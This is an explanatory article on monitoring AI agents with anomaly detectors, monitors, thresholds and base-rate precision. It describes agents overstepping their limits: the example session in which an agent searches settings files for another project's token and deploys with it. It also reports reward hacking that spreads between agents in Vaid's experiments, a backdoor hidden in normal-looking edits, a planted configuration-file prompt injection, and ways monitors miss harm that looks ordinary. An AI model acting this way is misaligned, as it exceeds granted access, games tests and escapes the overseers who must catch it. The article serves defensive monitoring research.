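# Monitoring deployed AI agents as streaming anomaly detection

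## What an agent monitor watches and how it raises an alarm

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other services, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A monitor reads this activity, either while the agent works or afterwards, and decides whether to raise an alarm. Companies use monitors to catch ordinary mistakes and overreach as well as attacks. Monitoring is also a main method in AI control, a branch of AI safety research that tries to limit the harm an AI could do even if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

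Other fields worked on the same problem long before agents existed. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to detect shifts in a production process, and time-series anomaly detection is used to find unusual stretches in readings from power plants, patients and servers. In computer security, the founding text is Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). It proposed checking a computer's audit records against statistical profiles of normal use, on the hypothesis that a break-in would show up as abnormal use. The model doesn't depend on a particular machine or kind of attack, and many later intrusion detectors follow it.

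### From a session to an alarm

A session is one run of an agent on one task. It consists of steps, each a tool call with its arguments and result. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) writes the history of a session before step t as a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, where each a is an action and each o is its result. The agent chooses aₜ based on that history, its objective and the tools it has.

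The table shows an invented session, with invented scores, in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and deploy the result to a staging server, a copy of the live system used for testing. The fifth step is based on a real incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent. In that incident, an agent hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

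| Step | Tool and arguments | Result | Agent's written reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test file | File contents | See what the test expects | 2 |
| 2 | Edit the pricing code | Success | The rounding is wrong | 3 |
| 3 | Shell: run the tests | All pass | Fixed, now deploy | 2 |
| 4 | Shell: deploy to staging | Error: token expired | I need a valid token | 8 |
| 5 | Shell: search all settings files for tokens | One token, from another project | The user wants this deployed, so any working token will do | 64 |
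| 6 | Shell: deploy with that token | Success | Done | 91 |

Logging standards already have fields for nearly all of this data. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a shared vocabulary for log data, covers the session's identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the result, the messages in and out of the model, and the score that an evaluator returns. It also warns that messages, arguments and results may hold sensitive information, but an operator who filters them out for privacy also removes them from the monitor's input. The data for a single step can also arrive in two parts. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the session identifier, tool name and input are available before the tool runs, and the tool's response is available only afterwards.

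A monitor gives a step or a session a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 70, the monitor in the example raises an alarm at step 6, when the agent deploys with a token that nobody gave it. With the threshold at 50, it raises the alarm at step 5, while the agent is still searching.

The monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026) is a language model that reads the agent's tool calls, writes out its reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 0 (nothing suspicious, everything in line with the main task) to 100 (highly suspicious and likely malicious). One line of its instructions limits suspicion to cases where the agent shares sensitive information externally or uses it for some other nefarious purpose, so a monitor following that line might well not flag step 5. Anthropic's monitor blocks the same behaviour because the tokens could belong to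 a different task. The two monitors follow different policies, and comparing their scores would not show which policy is right.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measured this tradeoff on recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, using a monitor that tracks how often the agent loops. The monitor was used to detect task failure, which is much more common than harm. At a threshold of 0.957, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failed runs. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of them, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the higher threshold for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the lower one for alerting a person.

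Some monitors don't output a numeric score. Auto mode, the Anthropic monitor, outputs yes or no, and the wording of its prompt sets the threshold. A quick first pass is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second pass, which gets the same input and is instructed to reason carefully.

### What streaming demands

Bifet (2010), introducing the stream-mining software MOA, lists four standard constraints on algorithms for data streams: process one example at a time and inspect it at most once, use limited memory, work in limited time, and be ready to predict at any moment. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, add that a detector may not look ahead. A monitor judging step 5 of an agent's run can therefore use only steps 1 to 5, even if step 6 would make the verdict obvious.

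Much published work doesn't meet that condition. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), written from an industry standpoint, explains that a proper streaming test computes each point's label from the data up to that point. Fitting the algorithm once on the whole data set is more convenient, and the paper finds few actual implementations of streaming algorithms.

*In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of method. A static method may use the entire series, past and future, to score any point. An online method learns from an initial batch, then stays fixed and scores each new point using that batch and a recent window. A streaming method, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, also updates its model as data arrive. Many static methods become online methods if an operator trains them on an initial batch and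 freezes them. A language-model monitor with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is closest to an online method, even though the activity it reads is a stream.

True labels, which record whether a session was actually harmful, arrive late or never. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, defines label delay as the time between the arrival of an observation and the arrival of its label. The delay can last months, and somebody has to store the observation until the label arrives. Labels are also scarce for agents. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overeager behaviour for testing auto mode, because each one required its model Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

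Some of these constraints affect an agent monitor more than others. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) argues that many assumptions in the stream literature match no typical practical application, and that ordinary batch learning would often be enough. This is partly true of agent logs. Operators can keep transcripts and reread them, so the one-look rule is not strict, and memory matters mostly because of the cost of running a language model on a long transcript. But a monitor that has to rule on a tool call before the call runs cannot wait for later events, and storing more transcripts does not produce labels.

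Sessions also divide the stream into pieces. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes continuous sequences, such as a heartbeat, from discrete ones, such as successive tests on a car maker's test bench. A single agent session looks more like one of those tests, because it has its own beginning and end and the next session may be unrelated. But the scores from thousands of sessions, taken in order, form one long series that an operator can watch for a change.

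### Four ways to build a monitor

The simplest monitor is a set of rules for known bad actions. An example in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation attaches a short script to the shell tool. When the agent is about to run an `rm` command, the script checks it for `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole directory without asking for confirmation, and blocks the call if it finds that text. Such a rule is fast and easy to read, but it misses any other command that would delete the same files. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guidance for coding agents, notes that heuristic rules also fail on errors that take an understanding of natural language to spot, and that some rules need manual adjustment for each new agent because agents differ in the actions available to them.

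A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, as a bank's fraud detector learns from past transactions. Its input can be the text of a step or the model's internal activations. OpenAI runs activation classifiers alongside automated investigators, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The difficulty is getting enough bad examples, and a collection of 52 would be a small training set.

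An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of bad behaviour. It learns what is normal from past activity, its reference data, and gives high scores to departures from that, whether or not they are harmful. Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis this way and illustrate it with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. In normal runs, the agent calls two tools to look up and analyse symptoms before it calls a department tool. TraceAegis learns this order from many runs, divides the runs into short units and attaches conditions to each unit. A new run fails the structural check if a department tool comes first. It fails the semantic check if the order is familiar but the content does not fit, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to ear, nose and throat. The detector needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a network gateway can log without access to the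 agent's prompts or reasoning.

The detector depends on clean reference data. Correia and colleagues call training "semi-supervised" when it uses only normal sequences and "unsupervised" when it uses unlabelled data. Unlabelled data may already contain misbehaviour, which the detector may then learn as normal.

Finally, an operator can write the policy in words and have a language model read the transcript. According to *Cadence*, such monitors catch reasoning errors that rules cannot, and they transfer between agents because they work on raw text. They are slower and more expensive per step. Auto mode belongs in this group, although Anthropic calls it a "classifier", because a prompted model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version first described) makes the judgement. It also has rules that let read-only tools and edits inside the project pass without a check, so only the remaining calls reach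 the model.

Auto mode's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose and the tool results. The prose could sway the monitor with rationalisations, such as the remark at step 5 that any working token will do, and a tool result may carry instructions that an attacker planted. In Anthropic's tests, adding prose and results made the monitor worse on the overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

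### Before the step or after it

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the strict form of checking in advance. When the agent issues a tool call, the monitor suspends execution, works out the state the call would produce and tests it against a policy. If the state fails the test, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and returns feedback to the agent; otherwise the tool runs. In the notation above, the monitor has the history and the proposed action aₜ but not the result oₜ. It can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait during each check.

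Auto mode also acts at this point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it in August as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the denial and looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the user makes the decisions again.

A review after the session can use every result without delaying the agent, but it comes too late to prevent the deployment at step 6. Other monitors run alongside the agent. *Cadence* describes one that calls a language model at fixed intervals without making the agent wait, so the agent may take further steps before any guidance arrives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another, which reads the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user, who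 may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built it because steps that look acceptable individually can together produce an outcome that nobody would approve.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a monitor has scored 1,000 finished sessions, and reviewers have established that 100 of them were harmful.

| Score | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 100 | 80 | 45 |
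| 40 to 69 | 15 | 90 |
| 0 to 39 | 5 | 765 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 70, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful sessions, a recall of 80%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises recall to 95%, but it triples the false-positive rate to 15% and reduces precision to 95 out of 230, about 41%. Some papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 for TraceAegis in a healthcare scenario and 0.96 in a procurement scenario, on a benchmark with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each.

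AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless session. If sessions in the same band count as tied, the harmful session scores higher in 79,875 pairs and ties in 8,775, so the AUROC is (79,875 + 4,387.5) / 90,000, or about 0.94. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An operator still has to run the monitor at a particular threshold, and AUROC does not measure how well it performs there.

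Published figures often use the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall, and often count tool calls instead of sessions. Anthropic's first results for auto mode do both. The quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions. Adding the second pass cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That 17% is about nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. For the August announcement, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the coding session of each of 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, a recall of 89%, and the testers refused 143. The earlier recall was 83%, but it was based on only 52 cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

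These figures are not enough to calculate precision. Anthropic measured false positives on one set of calls and misses on others, and precision also depends on how often dangerous calls occur in real traffic, which neither publication reports.

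## Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

An anomaly detector scores how unusual a session is, not how harmful it is. It therefore misses harmful sessions that look normal, and it wastes its operator's time by flagging unusual sessions that are harmless.

### Three kinds of anomaly

*Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the field's standard survey, describes the task as finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. It distinguishes point, contextual and collective anomalies, and an agent can produce all three.

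A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. If a customer-service agent that has only ever called booking tools runs a shell command, that call is a point anomaly, whatever the customer asked for.

A contextual anomaly is an action that is unusual in one setting but normal in another. Searching every settings file for access tokens is normal when the task is to replace expired tokens, but anomalous when a developer has asked for a bug fix and a deployment, as in the example session of the previous section. A detector can distinguish these cases only if it has information about the task.

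A collective anomaly is a group of observations that is unusual as a group, although each observation looks normal on its own. For example, a support agent routinely opens customer records, but opening 3,000 of them in alphabetical order during one session is unusual, even though each call looks normal. Clifton (2022) notes in lecture slides that collective anomalies require some relationship among the observations, such as a sequence. The steps of a session form a sequence. *A Formal Approach to Anomaly Detection* adds a combined type, the collective contextual anomaly. Opening 3,000 records would be normal for a yearly export but unusual for a single refund.

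### Learning a program's normal sequences

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced the classic security method for detecting anomalies in sequences. The method monitors system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Two complete runs of a program rarely produce the same sequence of calls, but the order of calls over short distances is very consistent. The method therefore records which calls follow which within a few positions, and counts departures from that record in new runs.

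It carries over directly to tool calls. Suppose a coding agent's one recorded normal session is: read, edit, test, edit, test, deploy. With a lookahead of two, the detector stores these pairs:

| Call | One position later | Two positions later |
|---|---|---|
| read | edit | test |
| edit | test | edit, deploy |
| test | edit, deploy | test |
| deploy | nothing | nothing |

A session of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, and the score is the fraction of those pairs missing from the table. The session with the token search is read, edit, test, deploy, search, deploy. With k = 2, it has 2 × (6 − 1.5) = 9 pairs, and four are missing from the table: search one position after deploy, deploy one position after search, search two positions after test, and deploy two positions after deploy. Two more invented sessions show how the score relates to harm.

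| Session | Calls | New pairs | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks for other people's tokens | read, edit, test, deploy, search, deploy | 4 of 9 (44%) | Yes |
| Agent consults the documentation first | read, look up, edit, test, deploy | 4 of 7 (57%) | No |
| Agent hides a backdoor in its edit | read, edit, test, deploy | 0 of 5 (0%) | Yes |

One normal session is far too little reference data. With more normal sessions, the table would soon include documentation lookups, and the harmless session would stop scoring high. The backdoor session would still score zero however much data the operator collected, because its calls and their order are normal.

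The example also depends on labelling shell commands by their purpose. In the raw log, the agent tests, searches and deploys through the same shell tool. A detector that used only tool names would receive the sequence "read, edit, shell, shell, shell, shell" and would find no new pairs when comparing it with the same normal session.

Forrest and colleagues tried the method on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They wrote 112 test messages to cover as many normal variations as possible. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs at a window of six calls, and almost no new pairs appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. Normal mail then gave no mismatches, partly because the researchers had added any mismatch from a normal message to the database.

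In the founding experiment, with a window of 11 calls, traces of successful attacks on sendmail mostly scored between 1.7% and 5.3%. An attack through an old mail alias called "decode" scored only 0.3%. A forwarding loop, in which two misconfigured accounts forward mail to each other, scored 2.3%, so an innocent mistake looked more anomalous than one of the real attacks.

Later researchers kept the short sequences but changed other parts of the method. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, also collected normal behaviour from live use. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) trained rules that generalise beyond the stored sequences. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux kernel extension that slows a program down when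 its call sequences become unusual. Slowing the program is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm, since a short delay disrupts a legitimate program less than blocking it would.

*A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. A modern machine runs many processes at once, so neighbouring entries in its log may be unrelated. The framework regroups the calls by the file or connection they act on before cutting them into short sequences, which reduces the number of distinct sequence features by about 75%. An agent that runs several tools or helper agents in parallel produces the same kind of mixed log.

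### The argument for anomaly detection

The case for watching agents this way has three premises:

1. Harmful sessions are rare.
2. Harmful sessions look different from normal work.
3. A detector can learn normal work from past activity.

If all three premises hold, the harmful sessions are among the unusual ones, and an operator can find them without any examples of harm to train on. This is a large advantage when there are only dozens of labelled cases. But the premises don't establish how many of the unusual sessions are harmful, so most of a detector's alarms could still be for odd but innocent work.

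Premise 3 held for sendmail because, as Forrest and colleagues explain, most programs have fixed code with system calls at fixed places in it. They also restricted the method to privileged programs, which do a narrow range of things. In an agent, a language model chooses each step instead, and users keep bringing it new tasks. Some agents still resemble sendmail. For example, the hospital triage agent on which Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis follows a set workflow, and its normal runs average fewer than five tool calls. A general coding agent resembles sendmail much less and routinely receives novel but harmless tasks. More reference data reduces the false alarms these tasks cause, but a harmful session can also contain any pair of calls that the detector learns to accept.

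Premise 2 fails when a harmful act consists of ordinary steps. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who uses somebody else's account, because a stolen login leads to normal system calls. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual machines, describes attackers who deliberately "live off the land" by using legitimate tools already on the computer, such as Windows PowerShell, so that their activity closely resembles routine administration. A misbehaving agent normally acts through the tools its operator gave it, so it may leak a file with the same call it would use to deliver a report. The two uses differ in the call's arguments and in how the call fits the task, and a detector that records neither cannot tell them apart.

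Misbehaviour can become common quickly, so even premise 1, which seems the safest, is open to doubt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade any workaround and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer only for that test's input.

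Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced that increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

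Catching cheats gave limited protection against later cheating. An AI reviewer that labelled the submissions approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Cheating also carried over to the next task. When agents got a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

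Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

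The effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. There is less evidence from real deployments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring ways to cheat.

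If an operator gathers an anomaly detector's reference data from teams in which agents cheat in 94 of 100 sessions, the detector will learn cheating as normal. It may give its highest scores to the six honest sessions, especially any in which an agent stops and reports the faulty test. This is an inference from Vaid, which did not test an anomaly detector. Vaid's own way of counting cheats did not have this weakness, because it used a fixed definition of cheating that stays the same however common cheating becomes. A program flagged code that fitted the definition, and language-model readers who did not know the experimental condition confirmed the flags.

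Premise 1 should therefore say that harm must be rare in the reference data. Harm may be common in live activity, as long as the operator learned "normal" from clean sessions. This makes the premise easier to satisfy in one respect, since the operator controls what goes into the reference data, but somebody has to check those sessions by a standard other than how usual they are.

### What an anomaly means

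The best-known objection to anomaly detection in security comes from Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which examines why machine learning was so rarely used in real network intrusion detection. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new ones. A detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything else as suspect, and network traffic is so varied that much harmless activity falls outside any training set.

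They call the further difficulty a semantic gap. A detector can report that a computer's web traffic does not match its usual profile, but the person who receives the report needs to know whether this is an attack and what to do about it. That depends partly on local policy, which statistics of past traffic do not include. Agent monitoring has the same gap. If an agent finds a token, the frequency of token searches doesn't show whether the agent has permission to use it.

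One response, which Sommer and Paxson recommend, is to narrow the detector's scope. A detector for one kind of attack in one setting can use a model of normal behaviour in which a departure means something specific. Forrest and colleagues kept a separate database for each program. When they compared an ordinary file-transfer program with sendmail's database, over 30% of the file-transfer program's sequences counted as abnormal at a window of six, though nothing was wrong with the program. The equivalent for agents is a separate model of normal behaviour for each workflow, which works well for a triage or purchasing agent but poorly for a general assistant.

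Another option is to give the monitor context, above all the user's task. It can then flag calls that don't fit the request, rather than calls that are merely unusual, which is much closer to what a reviewer needs. It still can't distinguish a mistake from sabotage, since an agent that misunderstands its task also makes calls that don't fit.

The newest approach is to have a language model interpret the anomaly. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) argues that such models can read logs as text, explain an event in context and reduce noise. It also lists the obstacles: logs can exceed a model's input limit, the meaning often lies in a pattern across many entries, and analysts need accurate output they can act on.

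A fluent explanation may also have little to do with why a detector raised an alert. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) audits detectors that look for employees who misuse their access. These detectors describe each working day as text, and a language model trained on such text from workers with no recorded misuse scores the day by how badly it predicts the words. The score shows which words were hard to predict, but not what the model relied on. The audit found that the score, the choice of internal features and how those features are tested each limit the conclusions an explanation can support. It also states that an alert is not evidence of misconduct.

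An operator can avoid part of this problem by having a second model judge each flagged session against the written policy, rather than explain the detector's score. The anomaly detector then only selects sessions for closer review, and the policy defines what counts as harm. This closes much of the semantic gap for flagged sessions, but it doesn't help with the backdoor session with zero new pairs, because the second model would never see it.

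### Detectors built for agents

TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, checks each unit of a run separately and takes into account the conditions that led to it. The method first arranges a workflow's tools in levels according to where they occur in normal runs. Tools on the same level may come in any order. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress can go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The method then splits such a run into two units, one for each department, so a new order of departments does not raise an alarm. Finally, a language model merges the conditions it finds in many runs. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain in another, the rule for the orthopaedics unit accepts both.

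In the paper's results table, TraceAegis using DeepSeek-V3 has an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for procurement, the reverse of the order in the paper's introduction. Without the rules, the same model scored 0.850 for the clinic. The rules helped most on runs whose steps followed a familiar order but had the wrong content. The model alone detected 113 of 150 such runs, while TraceAegis detected 148.

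Splitting the runs into units was essential. Without it, F1 fell to 0.756, lower than with no rules, because the rules mixed several departments together and left out conditions. An inaccurate description of normal behaviour can therefore be worse than having no description.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a vulnerability-detection agent inside a technology company while the company's own testers, called a red team, attacked it. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 planted anomalies in the order or content of the steps, a recall of 94%. Recall doesn't measure false alarms.

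In this design, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them. This matters in light of Vaid's results, because if a misbehaving session gets into the reference data, the order of steps it used stays acceptable permanently.

Advani (2026) shows in *Trajectory Guard* that a detector performs worse when it ignores order and task. Advani first turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings over each run, which treats the whole run as a single point. Of three standard methods for finding outliers among these averages, the best reached an F1 of 0.69 and the other two about 0.54, because one bad step barely changes an average over many good ones. Training a model to match runs with their tasks, and so to find contextual anomalies, raised F1 to about 0.82.

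Trajectory Guard itself combines that matching with a recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence. Because it learns from good runs only, it should rebuild a malformed one badly. Training minimises the sum

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

where the first term is large when a task lies further from its own run than from the runs of other tasks, and the second is the error in rebuilding the steps. On validation data, the first term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the second alone 0.75 and both together 0.92.

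Prompted language models did about as well on the synthetic test runs, with an F1 of up to 0.95, so the detector's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run, while they take more than 500. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, and an agent that works for hours takes far more steps than that. The score drops on longer runs because 128 numbers can hold only a limited amount of information, and long but valid runs begin to look anomalous.

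The detector in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a trained classifier, despite its name. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tens of thousands of runs, half of them with an error that another model had inserted. The detector classifies a run as normal or anomalous and identifies the first bad step, so that the agent can go back to that point and try again. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, from 70% to 82%, and its accuracy in locating the error from about 6% to 54%.

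Detection also transferred well to a kind of task left out of training, with an F1 of 83%, almost the same as with full training. Locating the error transferred less well, at 38% against 53% with full training. But TrajAD's anomalies are failed tasks, wasted steps and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. An agent that stole data correctly and efficiently would fit none of these categories, so the scores measure how well the model finds poor work and give little evidence of how well it would find malice.

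*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies the reworded first premise. Its test agent, which handles airline and retail customers, completed the task in only 64 of 660 runs, so a detector trained on all the runs would have classified failure as normal. The paper's detector is trained only on "trusted" runs, which an operator can recognise by their outcome, in this case the final state of the database.

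The detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model, just before each step. It calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ over trusted runs and scores step t by

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where hₜ is the list of d activations at that step. This is the typical distance from normal, in standard deviations. A run's score is its highest step score, which keeps one strange step from vanishing in an average.

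Naagarajan and Streif's detector had an AUROC of 0.787, with a 95% interval of 0.708 to 0.857. Step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. When they removed the influence of transcript length, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. Part of its apparent ability to identify failures therefore comes from run length, which is an unreliable signal. Failed runs tended to be longer in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks.

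A detector based on the text of the run scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when a local open model did, although the agent was the same. Its learned standard for normal behaviour depended partly on how the customer wrote. The activation detector's score changed little, from 0.781 to 0.810.

Most failures in this test were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and politely handed the customer to a human. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained a step that demonstrably made the goal unreachable. On a subset of failures in which no tool returned an error, the detector's AUROC was 0.624, and its uncertainty interval extended almost down to chance. With a threshold that passes 90% of good runs, a quarter of alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace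 that review.

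## Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Naagarajan and Streif calculated that precision drops as failures become rarer. This happens with any monitor, whether it is a set of rules, a trained classifier or a language model. When harm is rare, harmless sessions are so numerous that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful sessions.

### From recall to precision

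Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, πN are harmful, and the monitor flags πNR of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given harm, which a test can measure, into the probability of harm given an alarm, which a reviewer wants to know.

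Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each day the monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Precision is 8 out of 1,008, or 0.8%.

Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 10 harmful sessions would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only 8 false alarms a day. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, 1/125 of its current rate. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or less than one false alarm a day.

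The table shows the same monitor at other base rates.

| Harmful sessions per 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate at which half the alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (8%) | 6,400 | 920 | 87% | 7% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,600 | 980 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 80 | 999 | 7% | 0.08% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.008% |

Bayes' rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

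precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by R/F, which does not depend on the base rate. In the example, R/F is 80, so an alarm raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 125. Alarms are useful because they narrow the search from 100,000 sessions to 1,008, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. But the odds are still far too low to treat an alarm as proof of harm, so operators often run a second, stricter check on the sessions the first one flags.

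### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this reasoning to detecting computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

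Axelsson then considers a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties too. The machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about 10 records, an estimate from an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in system logs. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, and π is 0.00002.

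With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect recall, about 66% of alarms would be correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share would fall to 58%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be correct, and the officer would receive 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

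In 1999, Axelsson doubted that even detectors with fixed rules for known attacks could meet this requirement. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only about one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would have been correct. A few came close to the required rate, including the best system in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA and a statistical model of the system calls made by privileged Unix programs, the kind of narrow target Forrest and colleagues had also worked on.

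Even these good results may overstate how well the detectors would perform in use. Axelsson suspected that the background traffic in the DARPA evaluation hardly varied between training and testing, so the detectors would not have been tested on the new but harmless activity that causes false alarms in use. Axelsson also called the assumed probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. With 20 intrusions a day instead of two, the acceptable false-positive rate would be ten times higher, but still only about 1 in 10,000.

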